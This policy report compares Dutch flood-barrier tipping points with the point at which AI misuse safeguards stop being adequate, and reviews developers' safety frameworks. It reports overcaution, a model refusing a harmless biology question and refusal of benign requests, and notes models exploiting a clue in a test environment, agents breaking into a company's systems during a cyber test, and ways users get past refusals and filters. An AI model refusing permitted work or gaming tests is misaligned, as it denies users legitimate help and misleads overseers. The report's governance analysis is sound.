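# Capability levels at which AI misuse safeguards stop being adequate

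## What is an adaptation tipping point, and how does the idea carry over to AI safeguards?

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Safeguards include training the model to decline certain requests, screening with separate programs, checking who the user is, and protecting the files that hold the model. A safeguard can become inadequate even if no one weakens it, because how well it works depends partly on how capable the model is. For example, a filter that lets through one dangerous answer in a thousand matters little if the model knows no more than a textbook, but may matter a great deal if the model can coach a novice through laboratory work.

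An adaptation tipping point is the amount of change at which a measure no longer meets its stated objective. Dutch planners developed the concept for water management, where a storm surge barrier becomes less effective as the sea rises, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The equivalent for AI is an expiry level, which is the level of AI capability at which a safeguard no longer meets its objective.

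### Starting from the measure

Researchers who study climate impacts usually start with a scenario of future emissions, work out its effect on temperature and sea level, estimate the damage, and then ask what to do about it. Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, started at what they called the "opposite end of the effect chain". They took the strategies the Netherlands already used to manage its water and asked how much change would keep each one from meeting its objectives. They then used the scenarios to estimate when that much change might occur. The study covered flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour.

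Kwadijk and colleagues found that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the Netherlands than to cause flooding, even though about a quarter of the country lies below mean sea level. As the sea rises, salt water pushes further up the rivers and seeps into low-lying land from below, and water managers need more river water to flush it out.

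Later modelling reached a similar conclusion. Friocourt, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Extreme Sea Level Rise on the National Strategies*, assessed rises of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 metres, regardless of when they might occur. They concluded that the Netherlands can maintain its present level of flood protection up to a rise of 3 metres, given much higher dikes and a great deal of sand. But somewhere between 2 and 3 metres, the rivers no longer carry enough water to keep both the main waterways and the reclaimed land fresh.

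Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, defined adaptation tipping points as "the conditions under which an action no longer meets the clearly specified objectives". They called the time when those conditions occur the action's sell-by date. The tipping point depends on the action and its objective, but the sell-by date also depends on the scenario, and comes sooner if the sea rises faster. In the paper's illustrative plan, one action meets its targets for a century in all but one scenario, in which planners have to switch to another action.

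Planners typically find a measure's sell-by date by running the measure through a large set of scenarios and taking the median or quartiles of the results. Haasnoot and colleagues thought the date need only be "roughly right", and gave the example of a tipping point that arrives within 50 years on average, within 40 at the earliest and within 60 at the latest. Even with a range as wide as 20 years, a planner can judge whether work on a replacement has to start now.

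Climate scientists also use "tipping point" for an abrupt, self-reinforcing change such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but an adaptation tipping point need not be abrupt. After the sea rises another millimetre, a flood barrier can work exactly as it did the day before and yet no longer meet the standard people set for it. The threshold can also be a rate of change rather than a level. The tidal flats of the Dutch Wadden Sea begin to drown once the sea rises faster than about 6 to 10 millimetres a year, because sediment cannot come in quickly enough to keep up.

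### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier stands near Hoek van Holland, on the shipping route to Rotterdam. Its two gates, each 210 metres wide, stay open in ordinary weather. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, the gates close automatically when the water near Rotterdam is forecast to rise more than 3 metres above the national reference level (about average sea level). Engineers designed the barrier to withstand a surge of 5 metres.

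The barrier has to keep the sea out during a storm and leave the port open the rest of the time. The second requirement was in the original brief. According to the Watersnoodmuseum's *Maeslant Storm Surge Barrier*, entrants in the design competition had to propose a barrier that would close no more than once or twice in ten years.

The barrier now closes about once in 15 years. Modellers working for the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's plan for adapting to climate change, calculated what happens if the sea rises and the closing level stays the same. At 1 metre of rise, the barrier would close 3 times a year. At 1.5 metres, it would close 30 times a year, and ships could not reach or leave the inner port during many weeks of the storm season.

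Suppose the government decides to replace the barrier once it has to close more than once a year. Interpolating between the calculated frequencies on a logarithmic scale puts that tipping point at roughly 0.7 metres of sea level rise. Under the scenarios that the Delta Programme was using, the sea reaches that level around 2075 at the earliest. In a scenario with high emissions and rapid loss of Antarctic ice, it does so around 2060. The sell-by date is then fifteen years earlier, but the tipping point is still 0.7 metres because the gates and the criterion are the same. A new barrier can take 30 years to plan and build, so with a sell-by date of 2060 the government would have to decide around 2030.

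The barrier reaches this point by closing too often, while it can still hold back the sea. With the sea 0.7 metres higher, a storm that today lifts the water to 2.3 metres would be enough to shut the gates. Only a storm that today lifts it to about 4.3 metres would exceed the surge that the engineers designed for, and such storms are far rarer. The closing and design levels apply at somewhat different places, so these figures are approximate.

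Closing a barrier more often also makes a failure more likely in any given year, even if the gates are no worse than before. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), a Dutch news report, cites a norm that allows the Maeslant barrier to fail in one of every hundred closures. At one closure in 15 years, that allows one failure in 1,500 years. At 3 closures a year, it allows one in about 33 years, and at 30 a year, one in just over three years.

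The government could postpone this by letting the water rise higher before the gates close. Friocourt and colleagues calculated that under 2 metres of sea-level rise, raising the closing level by 1.25 metres would keep closures to once a year. This would allow for more than a metre of extra sea-level rise, but people who live on the water side of the dikes would be flooded more often. The Delta Programme's modellers expected that the river dikes upstream would also have to be raised, whereas Friocourt and colleagues found that for most stretches of dike the closing level makes hardly any difference to the height needed. Either way, an assessment of the barrier alone would miss the effects elsewhere.

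The choice of criterion also explains why Friocourt and colleagues found no hydraulic tipping point in the Dutch flood defence strategy up to 3 metres of sea level rise, although the barrier on its own reaches one at around 0.7 metres. They assessed how long the whole strategy would last, including upgrades. They let the closing level rise with the sea to keep closures below ten a year, and assumed that the country would replace its barriers once before 2200. The 0.7-metre figure is for one barrier under one fixed rule. A tipping point is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a single measure or a whole strategy, and whether upgrades are included.

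A measure can also miss its objective when the sea level hasn't changed. EenVandaag reported that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers fell short of their legal requirements in 2025 and that maintenance was behind schedule. Harold van Waveren, a flood-safety adviser who co-wrote the 2010 study, pointed to ageing software, including the Maeslant barrier's, which is due for replacement. A tipping point for sea-level rise assumes that the barrier is well maintained, so a neglected barrier may become inadequate after a smaller rise.

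### Four kinds of misuse safeguard

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a research institute for AI policy, covers five current practices. One is filtering the data a model learns from. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, puts that practice among methods that aim to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge or abilities. Another of the five practices is testing before release, which informs the choice of safeguards but doesn't block anyone by itself. The question of expiry is most pressing for safeguards that stand between a person and a capability the model already has, of which four kinds matter most.

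Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests but leaves the capability in the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that the model learns to use its capabilities selectively, depending partly on how legitimate and harmless a request appears. The model has to infer this from the request itself, which the user writes. Someone who invents a convincing context, or works up to the real question over many messages, may get an answer that a blunt request would not.

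A filter is a separate classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks harmful exchanges. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers build filters by instructing a second language model to judge the exchange, training a dedicated classifier, or attaching a simple "probe", a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A developer can replace a filter without retraining the model, much as an operator can update a barrier's software without changing the gates.

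An access control is a rule or check that decides who may use a model or one of its capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum also counts rules on how the model may interact with outside systems as access controls. For example, a developer might let anyone with an account use a model for ordinary programming, but let only firms whose identity it has checked use the model to find security flaws. An identity check gives the developer evidence about the user from outside the conversation, which refusal training does not.

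Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, against theft. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes the aim as keeping reckless actors from stealing and deploying unsafe systems. The other safeguards depend on weight security because a thief who has the weights can run the model on private machines without filters or account checks, and can train the refusals away. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, since its weights are available to download.

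### Putting the parts together

Each part of the Dutch method has a counterpart for AI. The table uses a filter against questions about biological weapons as its example. In the table, "uplift" means how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of causing harm.

| Part | Maeslant barrier | Filter on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Gates with a fixed closing level | Classifier with a fixed setting for what it blocks |
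| Objective | Keep storm surges out and close at most once a year | Keep uplift for novices under a stated limit and let ordinary biology questions through |
| Driver of change | Sea-level rise | Rising AI capability |
| Tipping point | About 0.7 metres | Expiry level |
| Scenario | Path of sea level over time | Path of AI capability over time |
| Sell-by date | About 2060 or 2075 | A range of dates |

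The objective in the last column has two parts, as the barrier's does, and a filter can fail at either. It can let too much through, or it can block too much legitimate work. A developer who sees the model growing more capable may make the filter stricter to hold the risk steady, but a stricter filter turns away more students, doctors and vaccine researchers. At some point it turns away so many that it no longer meets its objective, even though it still catches the dangerous questions, like a barrier that closes too often. Loosening the filter postpones that point but shifts risk onto possible victims of an attack, who are like the people living outside the dikes.

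An expiry level can therefore be set only once the safeguard's objective has been stated. The objective cannot be perfection, because by that standard every safeguard would have expired on its first day. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, Clifford judges none of the available methods wholly reliable.

Expiry levels are easy to confuse with the capability thresholds that AI developers already use. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish a tipping point from a trigger, which is the condition under which planners start an action they have prepared in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the leading developers' safety policies make effective use of triggers: Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI its "High" and "Critical" gates, and Google DeepMind its Critical Capability Levels. These rest on capability thresholds,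 which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. A threshold therefore marks how dangerous a model has become, while an expiry level marks the limit of what a particular safeguard can cope with. A filter might remain adequate well past a threshold or fail some way short of it, and only testing the filter can show which.

No published work appears to apply the term "adaptation tipping point" to AI safeguards. This report makes the analogy itself, though others have proposed similar ideas. Mengesha draws on Robust Decision Making, which tests a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures, and criticises developers' policies for lacking "pre-committed adaptation pathways" that reach beyond a single company. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate and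 environmental policy. It also notes that prominent AI governance frameworks provide for their own revision without specifying what kind of information should prompt a revision. An expiry level would be one example of such information.

The closest match in substance is *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). It argues that as more people become able to develop advanced AI, governance reaches a point where it can no longer rely solely on modifying what AI systems can do. It counts fine-tuning and filters as such modifications. However, it uses "adaptation" to mean society adjusting to AI, while in the Dutch usage it means changing the protective measure.

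The analogy is weakest in comparing the drivers, sea level and AI capability. Sea level is a single quantity that a gauge can measure, but AI capability is many quantities, and a model may be strong at finding software flaws and poor at laboratory work. Attackers also look for gaps in filters, which has no equivalent in sea-level rise, and developers keep changing their safeguards in response.

The limits of dikes are also easier to test in advance than those of AI safeguards. Friocourt and colleagues could model Dutch dikes under 3 metres of sea-level rise because their models rest mostly on the conservation of mass and momentum, which will still hold at that height. Even so, they expected confidence in the models to fall as the rise grew. Developers have no comparable law for predicting what a model two generations ahead will be able to do, or what its users will try with it. An expiry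 level for AI will therefore be a rougher figure than 0.7 metres, at least until a model near that level exists to test.

The Delta Programme's modellers found that a faster-rising sea can change which measures planners should choose, whereas planners had first assumed it would change only the dates. On the modellers' fastest path, a measure built for half a metre of rise might last 10 years instead of 65. At that rate, it can be better to skip the measure and build at once for a much higher sea. An AI developer has the same reason to skip a safeguard that will become inadequate before its replacement is ready, and to build a stronger one instead.

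## What makes a misuse safeguard adequate, and who decides?

The capability level at which an AI safeguard stops being adequate depends on the safeguard's objective, and AI developers have not settled on what that objective should be. The same is true of the Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands. If the Dutch government tolerated three closures a year instead of one, the same gates would remain adequate until the sea had risen by one metre instead of about 0.7.

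### Four standards and an invented case

An absolute limit caps the expected harm from misuse of a model, regardless of what other models people could have used instead. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They call such a cap a risk tolerance and think a company should express it as a probability and a severity of harm.

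A limit on added risk covers only the harm that would not have happened without the model. The result depends heavily on whether a company compares its model with a world without such AI or with the present world, where someone refused by one model can try another.

A company can aim for parity, which means matching the best safeguards in the industry. It can also commit to stopping a particular class of attacker, such as a biology graduate working alone, while accepting that a foreign intelligence service might get past its safeguards.

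Suppose a company puts a filter on a model that can coach people through laboratory work. All the numbers in this example are invented. With the filter running, there is a 4 in 10,000 chance each year that someone carries out a mass-casualty biological attack with the model's help. Without any AI, the same people would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. With a rival's model, which is slightly less capable but has a weaker filter, their chance would be 3.5 in 10,000. A skilled tester needs 40 hours to get past the company's filter and 100 hours to get past the best filter in the industry.

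| Standard | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year | 4 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Added risk of at most 1 in 10,000, compared with no AI | 3 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Added risk of at most 1 in 10,000, compared with the rival's model | 0.5 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Parity with the best filter in the industry | 40 hours against 100 | Fails |
| Stops a biology graduate working alone | The graduate gives up after a weekend | Passes |
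| Stops a well-funded team | The team hires a skilled tester and gets through | Fails |

If the rival withdraws its model, the added risk jumps from 0.5 to 3 in 10,000, and the filter fails a test it passed the day before, although neither the filter nor the company's model has changed. If the rival instead releases a more dangerous model, the company can make its own model more dangerous too and still pass. A safeguard judged against rivals therefore has no fixed capability level at which it stops being adequate. It becomes inadequate when the company's model gets too far ahead of the others. Parity depends even less on capability, because a filter can fail as soon as a competitor builds a better filter, even if no model has become more capable.

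If safeguards are judged by comparison with rivals, two companies with equally capable models and equally weak filters can also both pass, even though the risk would fall back to 1 in 10,000 if both withdrew their models. Each can show that it adds almost no risk, since an attacker it turned away would use the other company's model. Each company is still right about its own choice, because if only one tightened its filter, it would turn away students and vaccine researchers and prevent hardly any attacks.

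### What the three frameworks require

The leading developers' latest published frameworks are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table lists their capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, and the safeguards that should be in place at each.

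| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. Due: "ASL-3" protections, including filters, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties and security controls | "High": the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Due: security controls, and misuse safeguards before release | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Due: misuse safeguards backed by a safety case, and weight security at level "2+" |
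| Novel biological or chemical weapons | The model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Due: protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a threat without a human. Due: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No separate threshold |
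| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | "High": the model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Due: as for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. "Critical": the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets. Due: a halt, as above | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Due: as for biology |

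A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Google's "2+" refers to a scale of model-weight security devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Google also has a lower "tracked" level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm.

The standards for safeguards are much vaguer than the thresholds, which are fairly specific about what a model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework doesn't give the probability of such harm that OpenAI will accept. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that "sufficiently minimize"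 would fit any level of dangerous capability. Google requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Anthropic thinks a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, and all of them scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their frameworks, but neither has given a numerical probability of catastrophe that it would accept.

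The companies also use one comparison for their thresholds and another for their safeguards. For thresholds, they compare a model with the past. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, Google against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, against a world with only the best models of 2023. These comparisons stay fixed as AI improves, so a threshold does not rise just because people have become used to capable models.

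Google and OpenAI judge safeguards partly against what other companies have already released. If another company's public model is similarly capable and has weaker protections, Google considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition prevents the circular excuse in the invented case, since two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. But a single careless company could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

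Anthropic's original policy was closer to an absolute limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

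The current policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For its most advanced models, those able to automate AI research, the standard also depends on where competitors stand. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. Otherwise, it may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. It must disclose this in a published risk report, which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve if the argument plays a major role.

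### Thresholds without expiry levels

The three frameworks set capability levels at which new safeguards are due, but none sets a level at which an existing safeguard stops being adequate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines capability thresholds as points where a capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

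OpenAI comes closest to stating a capability level at which safeguards stop being adequate. It requires a halt at Critical until it has specified new safeguards, which implies that safeguards built for High are not enough there. That makes Critical an upper limit, but OpenAI set it where the danger changes in kind, without testing where the safeguards fail, and they could fail well before that.

Anthropic recommends that safeguards across the industry should hold against individuals and small teams at the lower of its two biology thresholds, and even against well-resourced attackers at the upper one. A filter that only just meets this recommendation at the lower threshold would therefore be inadequate at the upper one. At the upper threshold, however, Anthropic itself plans only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to give policymakers proposals for detecting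 and responding to such threats. The same filter could satisfy this plan and still fall short of the recommendation.

All three companies do recheck earlier judgements in some circumstances. Google carries out a new assessment if a later version of a model has gained enough capability that it could "materially undermine the justification" for considering the risk acceptable. This is nearly an expiry test, but Google does not say in advance how much capability that would take. OpenAI reviews a deployment again if conditions change so much that its earlier report on safeguards no longer reasonably applies, for example because it is about to let users retrain the model. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. These reviews resemble inspections of Dutch flood defences, but they don't specify the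 capability level at which the company expects its safeguards to become inadequate, as Dutch planners would do with a water level.

### How the companies have applied their thresholds

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, and it did not have to show that the older safeguards had failed.

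In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand by excluding sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, which is an input method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain, more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but the change also shows that a safeguard can become adequate because a developer loosened the standard rather than improved the safeguard.

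In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. By then, the company's models had been growing more capable between these two thresholds for eighteen months. For models in this range, the current policy requires filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which were part of its initial ASL-3 protections. But if a filter is only as hard to break in 2026 as it was in 2025, a more capable model has the same protection even though its misuse could do more harm. Anthropic says it also expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for the lower threshold, but does not guarantee it.

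OpenAI's models have a similar band in biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High but not Critical. Astra scored about 56% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts had averaged 22% and OpenAI had set its warning level at 31%. It exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for High when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because models now score so high that the tests may no longer distinguish between them. Astra did not reach the warning level on any of the four tests OpenAI now uses for Critical, three of them new, which concern the design of proteins and viruses.

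These tests can place a model between High and Critical, but they are poor at showing how close it is to Critical. Someone would need to know that to judge whether safeguards designed for the bottom of this range still suffice near the top. The warning levels for Critical are also tentative. OpenAI describes those for the three new tests as difficult to set, and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

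The most demanding decision so far concerned Astra's ability to attack computer systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already slowed down after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run.

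On 1 September OpenAI concluded, from strong but not entirely consistent evidence, that Astra had reached Critical. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra worked without human guidance for 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating but did not do so. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

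According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. In tests with jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also put filters around the model and at first limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It concluded that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and released the model two days later.

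It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It held back some training but continued smaller-scale work under the new controls. It had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August it still described the update as future work. If the new August requirements count as the missing standard, OpenAI complied. But it wrote that standard while preparing the model that had to meet it, and then judged the result itself.

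That gives the developer a lot of freedom, but the delays were real and presumably expensive. OpenAI also considered how the safeguards affected legitimate use. In biology, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe test requests, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, but it refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. OpenAI expected the cyber safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Whether the trade was a good one depends on how many harmless refusals a prevented attack is worth.

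### Who should set the standard?

At present, the companies decide whether their own safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards suffice. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say in most cases. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but this covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Anthropic requires outside reviewers to assess a risk report itself only when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times.

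Governments have started to give these frameworks legal weight. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting certain criteria. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the two regimes, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Under California's approach, a company that promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk can be found in violation only if someone can establish what that promise meant.

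The best argument for leaving the standard to developers is that they know the most and can change it fastest. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in time. It later found that lists of required controls were too rigid for future models. While replacing two of its biology tests, OpenAI discovered that some versions of Astra had picked up a clue to the answers from the name of a setting in the test environment. A regulator that had written that test and its pass mark into law would have been enforcing a faulty measure. Developers also hold evidence that they cannot safely publish, such as the details of successful jailbreaks.

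This is a good reason not to have legislators choose the tests, but a weaker one for letting a company choose how much risk other people should bear. The company gains from a release, while most of the possible victims of an attack have no say in the decision. A company can also change the limits it has promised to keep as its models approach them. Fortune (2025) reported that until April 2025, OpenAI's policy ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new policy may well be more sensible, since it takes safeguards into account, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

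Competition strengthens the case for an outside body. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk relative to one another, standards could weaken across the industry. Anthropic abandoned its unconditional commitment because it could not bind its competitors, whereas a regulator can. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. Google considers its recommended security levels effective only if the whole field applies them. But a regulator in one country could not bind developers in another, so Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence.

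The two cases are compatible if the objective is separated from the means of meeting it. Dutch law specifies what a storm surge barrier must achieve, and engineers work out how. An outside body could do the same for AI by stating the harm to prevent, the attackers to withstand, the acceptable probability of failure and the amount of legitimate work a safeguard may block. Developers would then propose safeguards, and independent testers with access to the confidential evidence would check them. The body could revise the tests every few months without changing the objective. It would still have to choose an acceptable probability of failure, which none of the three companies has done publicly, and defend that choice to people who think the probability should be zero.

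## Whose capability wears a safeguard down, and how can it be measured?

The "capability level" at which an AI safeguard stops being adequate combines three quantities. As the guarded model becomes more capable, people can do more harm once they get past the safeguard. Attackers with more capable tools are more likely to get past it. The safeguard can also prevent less harm as the AI that anyone can use freely becomes more capable.

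### How the three capabilities combine

Suppose an attacker has a chance *H* of causing a catastrophe with the guarded model's full help, and a smaller chance *F* with freely available tools alone. The attacker gets past the safeguard with probability *p*, and otherwise falls back on the free tools. The chance of a catastrophe is then *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Without the safeguard it would be *H*, so the safeguard lowers the chance by (1 − *p*)(*H* − *F*). The guarded model still adds *p*(*H* − *F*) to the risk from the free tools.

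The table applies this to a filter, with invented numbers. Apart from *p*, all figures are chances in 10,000.

| Case | *H* | *p* | *F* | Overall risk | Prevented by the filter | Added by the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| More capable guarded model | 20 | 10% | 1 | 2.9 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Better attack tools | 10 | 30% | 1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
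| Better free models | 10 | 10% | 8 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If the developer has promised to keep the overall risk below 2 in 10,000, the filter passes at the start and fails in the other three cases. If the developer has promised only that its model will add less than 1 in 10,000 to the risk from free tools, the filter fails when the guarded model or the attack tools improve, but passes easily when the free models improve. In that last case, it prevents 18% of the harm that an unguarded model would allow, down from 81%. Progress in free models can therefore help a filter meet the second promise even as the filter prevents much less harm.

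The formula assumes that all attackers are alike and that *p* does not depend on the guarded model. But a model is easier to misuse if it can read an encoding that its filter cannot.

The same level of capability can play all three roles in turn. A developer first guards a model that has it, and some months later an equally capable open-weight model gives attackers a new tool and everyone else a free substitute. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, recent open-weight models perform as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months. Because the lag changes, a single figure for the most advanced models may not represent all three capabilities.

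The capability that matters most also differs between safeguards. The entries below are judgements about how each safeguard works, since no published test appears to compare the sizes of the effects.

| Safeguard | Guarded model | Attackers' tools | Freely available AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Large effect: each answer that slips out is more useful | Smaller effect: an invented context can work without special tools | Large effect: a refused user can ask another model |
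| Filter | Large effect, especially if the model outgrows its filter | Large effect: software can search for gaps that take an expert hours to find | Large effect, as for refusal training |
| Access control | Large effect: an approved account is worth more | Large effect: forged documents, hijacked accounts, rebuilt tools | Large effect: people need no approval for a free model |
| Weight security | Large effect: a thief gets every capability at once | Very large effect: theft depends on hacking skill | Smaller effect: a rival state still wants whatever lead remains |

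Some developers of specialised biology models publish only part of their method or data, in some cases to limit misuse. Someone with a good enough coding agent could rebuild such a model without having to get past its access controls. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can do this from limited public information.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gives a small example of the effect of free models. A molecular biologist asked several models how a common laboratory method removes human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and the biologist graded two of their answers at 85%, above the 75% for Opus 5, Claude's previous version. One of the two answers cost five cents. In this case, the refusal denied a legitimate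 researcher Claude's answer without keeping the information from anyone, though the test was only one harmless question with one grader.

Developers can run the same biology tests on free models as on guarded ones. Attackers' tools need a different kind of test, one that measures how well they break safeguards, because a tool can do this well even if it contains no biological knowledge.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

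Researchers can test the biology capability of a model with safeguards by asking it questions, having novices plan an experiment with its help, or having them carry one out. Laboratory tests come closest to the harm that a safeguard should prevent, but they take the longest.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares them with people who have doctorates. Those with doctorates scored 38% on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the margin was almost 90%.

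As long as models scored below experts, companies could use such scores to help rule out serious danger (METR, 2026). A model that scores above experts might be dangerous, but the score alone doesn't show that it is, because a novice still has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and do the work.

AISI therefore also tested people, asking non-experts to write a protocol, or step-by-step plan, for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, the increase in the success rate depends on the internet-only group's rate. If 2% of that group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 9% with AI, and if 20% had succeeded, about 54%.

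Another computer-based study, which Scale Labs ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers, also found that novices with AI consistently outperformed novices with internet search alone. The novices with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks. A sceptical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the study's headline figure, a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, was a rise from 5% to 17%.

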